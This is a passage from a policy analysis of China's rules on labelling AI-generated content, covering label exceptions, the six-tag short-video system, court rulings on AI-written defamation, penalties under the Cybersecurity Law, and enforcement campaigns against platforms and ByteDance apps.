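An unlabelled copy under Article 9 omits only the explicit label. It keeps the metadata entry required by Article 5, so a platform can still recognise the picture as AI-generated. The CAC official who explained the Measures to reporters said that users must declare the content and add an explicit label before publishing it.

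It is less clear whether a normative document can allow unlabelled copies. Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a departmental rule, has no exception for users who ask for one. The official said only that providers may supply such copies if doing so doesn't violate other laws and regulations. The best argument for Article 9 is that Article 17 requires a label where a service may confuse *the public*, and a file sent to one customer hasn't reached the public yet. In practice, GenCo can probably rely on Article 9, since the CAC is the lead agency for both documents.

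### A film studio and a fraudster

Suppose a film studio asks GenCo in January for a clip of an ancient city at dusk. The studio requests a copy without the words "AI-generated" on screen because they would ruin the shot. GenCo logs the studio's account and supplies a video file with GenCo's name and an item number in the metadata.

An editor then cuts the clip into a scene, adjusts the colours and exports the result as a new file, which probably no longer contains the AIGC string. When the studio posts the trailer on a platform in October, it has to declare the AI-generated shot. By then GenCo may lawfully have deleted its log, unless another rule requires it to keep the log longer.

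As worded, Article 10 covers only what people publish through online platforms, not cinema screenings. The official's answer refers more broadly to any release to the public. If the state has separate rules on labels in film production, those apply first.

A fraudster could also request a picture of a sick child without a visible label, accept the agreement and post the picture on ShareOne with an appeal for donations. If he uploads the original file without declaring that it is AI-generated, ShareOne still finds the string in the metadata and tells viewers that the picture is AI-generated. But a screenshot of the picture would have neither a visible label nor a metadata entry.

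| | Film studio | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| File from GenCo | Metadata entry, no explicit label | Metadata entry, no explicit label |
| File posted online | New export, probably without the entry | Original with the entry, or a screenshot without it |
| Notice that viewers see | "May be AI-generated", based on the declaration | "AI-generated" for the original; "suspected" or nothing for the screenshot |
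| Route back to the account | The studio has declared the content under its own name | GenCo's log, if the entry or a watermark leads investigators to GenCo |

Without a watermark, the screenshot leaves investigators stuck even though GenCo has the fraudster's account on record.

Article 9 probably adds little to the risk of fraud, and it is a real convenience for honest customers. A sensible fraudster would avoid it, because the procedure records his request for an unlabelled picture of a sick child, and he could get much the same result by cropping a labelled one.

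### Removing labels and selling tools

The second paragraph of Article 10 bans every organisation and individual from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing the labels the Measures require, and from supplying others with tools or services for doing so. It also bans them from using improper labelling to harm other people's lawful rights. The Measures give no example of improper labelling, but a shop that got a competitor's genuine product photos marked as AI-generated might be one.

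Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions already prohibited deleting, altering and concealing labels. It doesn't mention forgery or the supply of tools.

The Measures don't define "maliciously". The word could cover anyone who knowingly removes a label, or only someone who does so to deceive or harm others. Suppose a designer paints over the label because it spoils a poster, then declares that the poster is AI-generated when she posts it. She has acted maliciously only on the first reading.

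The second reading is more sensible because viewers of the poster still get a notice, and Article 9 accepts that people can have good reasons for wanting an unlabelled copy. But Article 18 doesn't require malice, so the designer would be safer asking the provider for an unlabelled copy.

Many people remove all metadata from their pictures before posting them so that strangers can't see where they live. This also deletes the AIGC string, which they may never have heard of. Their motive is hardly malicious, but a fraudster could claim the same one, so an official would have to look at the circumstances, such as whether the person declared that the content was AI-generated and whether they made money from any deception.

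The ban on tools also covers only those for *malicious* tampering. Makers of ordinary photo software that can crop a picture or edit its metadata do not breach Article 10 merely because someone misuses it. A seller who advertises that platforms won't recognise the buyer's AI pictures has a much weaker defence.

Southern Metropolis Daily's *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台* (2026) found dozens of label-removal tools on second-hand marketplaces, mostly for 1 to 10 yuan. The newspaper's reporters generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several platforms without declaring that they were AI-generated. All the platforms added an AI notice within ten minutes. After the reporters ran the pictures through tools they had bought, the notices no longer appeared, and people began asking how to buy the earrings. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer, told the newspaper that selling these tools is a direct breach of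 Article 10.

The test suggests that removing a label costs very little, but it covered only a few pictures and doesn't show how often the tools work.

### Models on people's own machines

Some synthetic content is never labelled. Article 2 places the labelling duties on online service providers, and someone who downloads a free image model and runs it at home doesn't use one, so nobody has to write an AIGC string into the pictures. The ban on tampering protects only labels that the Measures require, so a user who switches off the software's default label has probably not breached it. The user's duty to declare begins only when they post the picture on a platform.

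People who run a model at home and sell the results online may count as generation providers, because an individual who offers the public a generation service can be one. CCTV's *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (October 2026) reported that some online shops made AI videos of celebrities to order, although the main Chinese video models generally prohibit this. One merchant offered videos of any star, and another took no responsibility for legal risks. If these merchants count as providers, their videos need both kinds of label. Officials would have to find the merchants to enforce this, and the merchants don't need to submit an app for an app store's review.

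Developers who only publish a model for others to download probably have no labelling duty under the Measures. Requiring them to build labelling into the model's software might help with casual users, but anyone who can edit the software could remove it.

### Six tags for every short video

Until 2026, users could avoid declaring synthetic content simply by ignoring the labelling function. The CAC has since removed this option for short videos.

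The CAC announced the change on 21 March. The plan has three measures: standard tags, a compulsory tagging step before publication and a phased review of existing videos (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced plans to standardise short video content labelling*, 2026). The CAC said inconsistent standards across platforms had let fictional stories, staged marketing and AI-generated content go unlabelled (Yang, *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*, 2026).

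Twelve platforms tested the system from March: Douyin, Kuaishou, Tencent, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili, Weibo, Taobao, JD, Pinduoduo, Alipay, Meituan and Baidu. The list includes online shops because they also carry short videos. Yicai Global (2026) reported the CAC's next announcement on 12 May, and MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) describes it as expanding the trial to all platforms.

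Uploaders now have to choose one of six tags before they can publish a short video:

- contains fictional or acted content
- contains AI-generated content
- contains marketing information
- reposted content
- personal opinion
- no label needed

The last tag is for genuine recordings of everyday life, and viewers don't see it. Platforms can offer further tags of their own.

Under Article 10 alone, someone who posted a deepfake without declaring it could say they had forgotten. Now they have to give a false answer, such as "no label needed", which makes that excuse less believable but doesn't help the platform detect that the answer is false. Many people will also tap the same tag every time without thinking.

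Choosing a single tag is awkward when a video fits several. An advertisement with an AI-generated actor and an invented story fits three. If a platform accepts only one and the uploader chooses "contains marketing information", viewers won't learn that the actor isn't real. Article 10 still requires users to declare synthetic content, so the AI tag would be the safest choice.

The tag states that the video contains AI-generated content, which is more definite than the "may be" notice Article 6 requires for declared content. A platform can easily reconcile the two by showing the tag as the uploader's statement and adding its own notice.

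Platforms must also go through existing short videos in batches and add or correct tags, according to China Daily's *短视频内容标注* (2026), a summary of the CAC's notice. The Measures didn't clearly require this.

In the roughly two months to 10 July, the main platforms corrected or added tags more than 1.27 million times, according to a CAC notice, *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of these cases involved AI. The accounts the CAC named had posted untagged staged scenes, such as quarrels between in-laws and a single father delivering food with his child, and the notice doesn't describe any of them as AI-generated.

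The new six-tag system doesn't cover written posts or still pictures. Someone who posts an AI-generated photo of a flood still has to declare it under Article 10, but the system doesn't stop them from publishing it undeclared.

### State television's test

About a month after the CAC's May announcement, reporters from the state broadcaster, CCTV, tried to post videos on all 12 trial platforms. CCTV's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) reported that ten of them required users to choose one of the six tags. JD and Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, let the reporters publish with one tap and never showed the tags.

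Kuaishou had added two optional warnings, about dangerous acts and upsetting content, and Weibo had added four further options.

Ten out of 12 is a modest result because these companies had been testing the system since March with the CAC's guidance. It also doesn't show how well smaller platforms were following the rules. In July the CAC reported that it had told local offices to summon some small and medium-sized platforms that had not strictly followed the tagging rules.

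The reporters checked only whether the choice appeared. They did not report testing whether anyone would correct the tag on a mislabelled AI-generated video.

### Three seconds and 5% of the width

According to Zhang Xiaowen's (2026) commentary on the state-run site China.com.cn, *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, the new rules set a stricter format for AI-generated videos, requiring a prominent "AI-generated" label within the first three seconds, no smaller than 5% of the picture's width.

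This doesn't match the Labelling Standard, which requires a label that appears in the opening frame and stays for at least two seconds, with text at least 5% of the picture's *shortest side* in height. If Zhang's figure refers to text height, a 1920 by 1080 landscape video would need letters 96 pixels high, rather than the 54 the standard requires. A label that first appeared after two and a half seconds would meet the commentary's rule but breach the standard.

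These figures don't seem to come from the official notice. China Daily's summary lists the notice's three tasks (the tags, the compulsory step and the review of new and old videos) but no rule on seconds or size. CCTV's report doesn't mention such a rule either, and the commentary cites no document for the figures.

Zhang may have been paraphrasing the standard with phone videos in mind. In an upright video, the width is the shortest side, so both rules give the same minimum size. Companies should follow the standard because it is mandatory.

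### Liability for what the AI wrote

Declaring that a video is AI-generated doesn't make it lawful. In October 2026 the actress Wu Yue complained that an account had cloned her face and voice to sell a skincare product. The video carried the notice "contains AI-generated content". CCTV said such labels had become a "shield" for people who violate others' rights, and reported that the CAC, in a campaign launched on 30 September, had told platforms not to relax their checks just because a video has an AI label.

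The Beijing Internet Court had already dealt with a similar excuse from a user who blamed the AI for false statements. The court published its account of the case, *AI生成不是免责事由* (2026), on 31 March. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) covered the ruling in July.

The case followed the death of a livestreaming host, which had drawn wide public attention. The defendant posted a video claiming that the host had worked 15 hours a day and that the host's team had pushed for more broadcasts after a doctor advised rest. The company that managed the host sued for damage to its reputation. It asked for an apology and 30,000 yuan to cover its losses and costs.

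The defendant, who had already deleted the video, argued that an AI had written the script, and submitted a screen recording as proof. In the recording, the defendant asked the AI for a spoken script that would discuss the death and encourage people to look after their health, then asked it to add material from online reports. The AI searched articles on several platforms and revised the text, which the defendant read out in the video without changes. The defendant argued that the statements therefore had a basis in published information.

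The court rejected this. It found that although the video didn't name the company, "the team" could only mean the company because the host was under contract to it. A person who uses generative AI to make and publish a video has a legal duty to carry out the necessary checks. The defendant hadn't named the sources or checked their reliability, and couldn't prove the claims about the working hours and the doctor. Viewers' criticism of the company in the comments showed that the video had harmed its reputation.

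The court ordered the defendant to publish an apology on the account and pay some compensation, though the court's description of the case doesn't give the amount. The judgment has taken effect.

China Daily adds that the defendant broke existing regulations by failing to label the video as AI-generated. The court's account doesn't mention a missing label. The court faulted the defendant for using unchecked facts and unnamed sources, so the defendant would probably have lost even with a correct declaration. The case is therefore better evidence about defamation than about how courts will apply Article 10.

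Unlike Tang, who denied using AI and won because the platform couldn't justify its finding, the defendant here went to some trouble to prove that an AI had written the text. This made no difference to the result.

A second ruling took the same approach. In June 2026, representatives of Yang Mi, the actress whose face appeared in the viral 2019 face-swap, announced that she had won a case against a user who published false AI-generated claims about her. 猛犸新闻's *律师：AI造谣杨幂恋情已违法 侵权者不能甩锅AI* (2026) quotes the judgment as finding that the defendant, as publisher, had a basic duty to check whether the content was true. The defendant apologised in writing and on video and paid compensation.

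Neither account explains how much checking is enough. The first defendant had asked the AI to consult published reports, which some people would consider research, but the court expected the user to check where the claims came from. For a video about a named person's health or working conditions, that would mean opening the articles and seeing whether any had a source.

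## Penalties and enforcement

The 2025 Measures set no fine amounts. Article 13 leaves penalties to higher-ranking documents. If GenCo left the AIGC string out of every picture it generated, its penalty would depend on which of those documents covers the breach.

### From Article 13 to a penalty

A platform whose software detects that an image is synthetic, but which leaves it up without a notice, breaches Article 6 of the Measures and Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions. The Algorithm Provisions set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan if the platform refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

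GenCo omitted metadata required by Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 22 of the Provisions only refers officials to laws and administrative regulations for penalties, with heavier punishment if a breach has serious consequences. The Generative AI Measures repeat the labelling duty in Article 12. Under Article 21 of the Measures, if no law or administrative regulation covers the case, officials can issue a warning or a public notice of criticism and set a deadline for correction. If GenCo refuses to make the correction, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service.

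This fallback does not include a fine. The April 2023 draft included one, but the regulators deleted it to balance regulation with technological development, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). A suspension can still cost a company more than a fine. If GenCo earned 50,000 yuan a day, two days offline would cost it 100,000 yuan, as much as the largest fine under the Algorithm Provisions.

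| Failure | Where the penalty comes from | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| ShareOne finds an unlabelled synthetic picture and adds no notice | Algorithm Provisions, Article 31 | Warning, criticism, correction order; then suspended updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| GenCo adds no metadata entry | Generative AI Measures, Article 21 | Warning, criticism, correction order; then suspension of the service |
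| GenCo gives false information in its algorithm filing | Algorithm Provisions, Article 33 | Loss of the filing, warning, criticism; in serious cases suspended updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| An app store doesn't ask whether an app generates content | No clear source | Probably a summons or a correction order |
| A user doesn't declare a synthetic picture | No clear source | Action by the platform under its user agreement |

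The first three rows apply only where no higher-ranking document already covers the failure or, for the false filing, where officials choose this route.

The app store avoids a penalty because Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions covers only deep synthesis providers and the companies that supply them with technology. Users face penalties mainly for what they do with the content. For example, the fraudster with the picture of a sick child could face police detention or prosecution for the fraud, whether or not he had declared the picture as AI-generated.

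If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC must have other bodies take technical and other necessary measures against it under Article 20 of the Generative AI Measures. In practice, that would mean blocking the service.

### The Cybersecurity Law since January 2026

All three departmental rules name the Cybersecurity Law as a legal basis. Fang Yu, in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, calls it the main parent law for rules and normative documents on online content. The legislature amended the law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026.

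According to the Law Library of Congress, the amendments added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, computing power and training data. They did not add a penalty for missing labels. In the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter on legal liability doesn't mention labels.

The most relevant penalty, in Article 69, applies to network operators, a term that covers practically any online service. It applies when an operator discovers information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit and fails to stop it, delete it, keep records or report it, or when the operator ignores an official order to stop such information.

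| Seriousness | Fine for the company | Fine for the people responsible | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, at the officials' discretion | None | Correction order, warning and public notice of criticism |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan | Officials may suspend the business, close the site or app, or revoke its licence |
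| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan | Officials must order a suspension, closure or loss of licence |

The highest fine for a company had been 500,000 yuan, so the amendments raised it twentyfold, according to DLA Piper (2025).

A missing label doesn't in itself make a picture prohibited, because the labelling duties come from departmental rules and a normative document. ShareOne's liability for the bridge picture therefore depends on how officials classify it. If they treat it as an ordinary synthetic picture without a notice, the fine is at most 100,000 yuan. If they decide it is an illegal rumour, and ShareOne knowingly left it up, the fine could in principle reach 10 million yuan, even if the picture had carried an "AI-generated" notice.

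Officials could try to punish missing labels under two other articles, but neither fits well. Article 61 punishes failures in general network security, with the same top fine of 10 million yuan, but it is aimed at problems such as data leaks. Article 62 covers providers that don't promptly deal with security defects, vulnerabilities "or other risks" in their products. An official might count missing labels as such a risk, but the surrounding words suggest that the phrase refers to software flaws.

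Latham & Watkins expects only operators of critical infrastructure to face the 10 million yuan fine in practice, and puts the likely maximum for everyone else at 2 million yuan (*China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement*, 2026). The firm reasons that the law's example of the worst consequences is the failure of critical infrastructure. But that example is in Article 61. Article 69, which covers illegal content, doesn't define "exceptionally severe", as the firm's own table shows, so a social media platform that violates it can't rely on the lower figure.

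The amended law also refers officials to leniency rules, under which they can waive a penalty if the breach was minor, caused no harm and the company corrected it promptly. They may also waive it for a first offence that did only minor harm. A developer whose update accidentally switched off the metadata entry for an afternoon would have a good case for leniency, unlike one that had never built the function.

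### Summonses, suspensions and app stores

Officials often begin with a summons (约谈). Under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, authorities at provincial level or above can summon a company's legal representative or head if its network poses a fairly serious security risk. The company must then fix the problem. A summons is not a formal penalty, but it alerts someone with the authority to assign engineers to the problem. Officials usually also issue a correction order, and a company that ignores the order risks the heavier sanctions.

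A warning is a formal penalty, although it carries no fine. Article 70 of the law also requires the authorities to enter violations in credit records and publish them, in line with other legislation, so a violation may harm a company's reputation even after the company has corrected it.

Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions lets officials act faster when they find a relatively large information security risk, by requiring the provider to stop updating its service or registering new users until it has dealt with the risk. For a new app that depends on rapid growth, a month without new users could be worse than a fine.

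App stores also help enforce the rules. Article 13 of the same Provisions requires them to check whether a deep synthesis app has completed its security assessment and filing. If an app breaks state rules, they must refuse it, warn the developer, suspend the service or remove the app. Removal prevents new downloads, but people who already have the app can often keep using it.

### Labels in the filing procedure

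Article 12 of the 2025 Measures gets much of its force from its link to algorithm filings. A service that has to file its algorithm must do so within ten working days of launch. The authorities then have 30 working days to register a complete filing, and they don't register an incomplete one. Since Article 12 requires companies to include material about their labels, officials could treat a filing without it as incomplete, which would leave the company with no filing number to show an app store.

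Some tools also need a security assessment, for which companies must submit the same material. Article 15 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires one for tools that generate or edit faces or voices, or that produce objects or scenes that may affect national security or the national image.

These procedures are more useful for finding out whether a company has built a labelling function than for checking whether the function still works a year later, when the company may have a new model and a redesigned export menu. If a company lied about its labels in a filing, Article 33 of the Algorithm Provisions allows the authorities to cancel the filing and, in serious cases, fine the company.

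### The first campaign and the first cases

The CAC launched a national campaign against AI misuse on 30 April 2025, four months before the 2025 Measures took effect. Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) reported that it would run for three months in two phases. Missing labels were one of six targets in the first phase, alongside unregistered AI products, "one-click undressing" tools, careless use of training data, weak security and unreliable medical or financial advice. China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) translates the full list. The CAC criticised generation providers for leaving out explicit and implicit labels, and platforms for not detecting synthetic content.

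*Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reported that the CAC had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts by 20 June. In Zhejiang province, platforms had intercepted or deleted more than 25.5 million items and queries. This is so much larger than the national figure that the two must count different things. The reporting channel set up by Beijing's regulator had handled only 26 reports.

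The CAC issued the first known penalties under the 2025 Measures on 25 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, it issued warnings and correction orders to mobile apps that failed to meet the labelling requirements, and had some of them removed from app stores.

On 12 February 2026 the CAC announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode (2026). The accounts had used AI to make up stories, impersonate public figures and invent incidents. Li (2026) listed Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat among the platforms. Li called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since the labelling rules began, and it was at least the first with large numbers of penalties and removals.

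Every violation that TechNode lists involves deception as well as a missing label. The law firm Merits & Tree, in its monthly bulletin *人工智能月刊* (2026), likewise describes the action as targeting false information spread without AI labels. The action therefore doesn't show what happens to someone who posts harmless AI-generated content without a label.

A day later, Xiaohongshu said it would apply a milder sanction to ordinary users by limiting the reach of unlabelled AI-generated posts, according to *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026). Users had complained about fake videos of public figures after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video model with very realistic output. A platform can apply this sanction to thousands of posts a day without deciding which legal category each one falls into, although Tang's case shows that it needs evidence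 if a user objects.

### Three ByteDance products

On 28 April 2026 the CAC took action against three products from ByteDance, one of China's largest internet companies and the owner of Douyin. The products were Jianying, a video editor known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, or Catbox, an app for chatting with AI characters; and Jimeng AI, or Dreamina, which generates images and video (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Inspectors had found that none of the three labelled AI content effectively.

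The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Generative AI Measures and the 2025 Measures, according to TechNode. An official tracing Article 13 back to the higher laws behind it would consult the same documents. The local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problems and issued warnings.

Officials also took action against individuals, but the reports describe it differently. China Daily reported "strict penalties on responsible personnel", while TechNode reported "stricter accountability", which could mean discipline within the company. The Generative AI Measures provide no penalties for individual employees, so to fine anyone, officials would have had to use an article of the Cybersecurity Law, and the reports don't mention one.

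Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. It also remains unclear whether the products lacked explicit labels, metadata entries or both, how many files were affected and how long the problem lasted. The announcement showed competitors that large companies can be penalised, but gave them little guidance on how to avoid the same mistake.

The choice of Jianying makes sense, whatever the exact fault was. Many people edit AI-generated clips before posting them, so one popular editor that loses labels on export can leave clips from many generators unlabelled, even if the generators labelled them properly.

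No report mentions a fine for ByteDance itself. Even the legal maximum of 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars) would be small for a company of its size. Suspending Jianying would have been a far more serious penalty, but the authorities did not announce a suspension.

### Staged poverty and rewritten classics

The short-video tagging system requires uploaders to choose one of six tags. In the roughly two months to 10 July 2026, the main platforms removed more than 241,000 videos, penalised more than 21,000 accounts and corrected or added tags more than 1.275 million times, according to the CAC's July notice. Correction was the normal response, with about five tags corrected or added for every video removed.

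The notice names 18 accounts, all for posting untagged staged scenes rather than AI-generated content. One group played on sympathy for disabled people or sick children. Another showed a delivery rider scraping a luxury car. A third invented good deeds, such as a Bentley driver rescuing newlyweds abandoned on a motorway. Platforms barred some of these accounts from posting and closed others.

In a September 2026 notice on the second phase of a newer campaign against misuse of AI applications, the CAC said authorities and platforms had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

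Most of the published examples would have been a problem with or without a label:

- fake disaster footage and digital humans that misled older people
- face-swapped celebrities in vulgar dances
- violent or disturbing videos
- cartoons showing the abuse of children
- software that runs fake accounts automatically
- AI characters with pornographic profiles or dialogue

The notice first describes several accounts that used AI to rewrite scenes from classic novels such as *Journey to the West*, changing the heroes' personalities and adding lurid plots. Hardly anyone would mistake such a clip for real events, and the notice doesn't mention missing labels in these cases.

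Xinhua reported that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had stepped up their compliance with the labelling rules, and that the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were rechecking existing apps. Rechecking could fix a weakness in Article 7 of the 2025 Measures, which requires stores to check an app only when a developer submits it. The CAC said that AI services that refused to correct problems could face warnings, fines, removal from stores or closure, but it did not specify the size of the fines.

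### What the counts measure

| Reported | Content removed or dealt with | Accounts penalised | Other figures | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 960,000 items | 3,700 | 3,500 AI products | AI misuse, before the 2025 Measures took effect |
| February 2026 | 543,000 items | 13,421 | None | False or misleading AI content without labels |
| July 2026 | 241,000 short videos | 21,000 | 1.275 million tags corrected or added | All six short-video tags |
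| September 2026 | 5.61 million items | 49,000 | 2,400 websites and apps | AI misuse in general |

Only the February figures mainly concern missing AI labels, and even those cover posts that were also deceptive. Adding the rows together would combine cases involving fake disasters, staged family quarrels and pornographic chatbots.

The rise from 960,000 items to 5.61 million may have causes other than worse compliance. Platforms may have improved their detection, or officials may have asked them to look for more types of content. There was also much more AI content to find. People in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

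None of the figures measures the share of AI content that carries a label, which is needed to judge compliance. If platforms removed 500,000 unlabelled items in a month, for example, that would be most of the 600,000 such items users might have posted, but less than 1% of 60 million.

The tests that come closest to measuring compliance are two small ones by journalists. CCTV checked the tagging step on 12 platforms, and Southern Metropolis Daily ran an experiment with jewellery pictures. Neither test was designed to estimate a national compliance rate.

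An auditor could repeat Indicator's test with the main Chinese services and platforms, checking each file for both kinds of label before posting it. Including screenshots and edited copies would show how much the platforms' labelling depends on metadata. Measuring how often real users declare synthetic content is harder, because the auditor would first have to know which of their posts are synthetic.

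### Consumer protection or control of speech

The CAC presents labels mainly as protection for the public. A CAC official said the 2025 Measures would help users recognise false information and reduce the harm from misuse of AI. State media make the same case with everyday examples. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI-generated video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025. He actually drove a van worth less than a tenth as much, but the video brought him congratulations and calls from "old friends" who wanted loans.

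Xinhua is a state news agency, so its approval is weak evidence of the regulators' motives. But the rules fit this explanation fairly well. The 2025 Measures do not list forbidden opinions, and they apply to a fake Maybach as much as to a fake speech. The action against ByteDance concerned poor labelling by its tools, not specific content made with them. In July the CAC also punished accounts for inventing uplifting stories, which a regulator that only wanted to suppress complaints would have had little reason to do.

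The other reading is that labels help the state control what people say. The analyst Holger Mueller came close to this when he asked whether the labels were aimed more at the government than at users. The strongest evidence is in documents related to the Measures. Article 4 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires services to keep to the correct political direction, and Article 6 bans their use for illegal activities that damage the national image. The Generative AI Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must describe their labels in the same filings and assessments that officials use to supervise services able to influence public opinion.

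The campaigns also treat deception and dissent together. The second phase of the 2025 campaign covered AI-made rumours, but its targets included "malicious interpretations of major policies". Such interpretations can be unwelcome without being false, and a label wouldn't make them more acceptable. The CAC also announced a month-long clean-up for the Spring Festival holiday on the day it published the February cases. Jiang (2026) reported in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* that the clean-up would target AI misuse, misinformation and "the malicious incitement of negative sentiments".

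This evidence is stronger against the campaigns than against the labels. China restricted political speech online long before it required AI labels, and officials can delete a critical post under other rules whether or not it is labelled. The labelling system makes it easier to trace a file to the person who made it and provides another reason to act against a post. Many users will at some point forget to declare that content is AI-generated, so an official or platform could overlook the omission in a cat video but enforce the rule against a satirical video.

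The published figures don't show whether this happens often, because they don't separate scams and fake disasters from political content. The named cases are mostly scams, impersonation and vulgarity, but the CAC chose which cases to publish and would have little reason to publicize one in which the only harm was embarrassment to an official.
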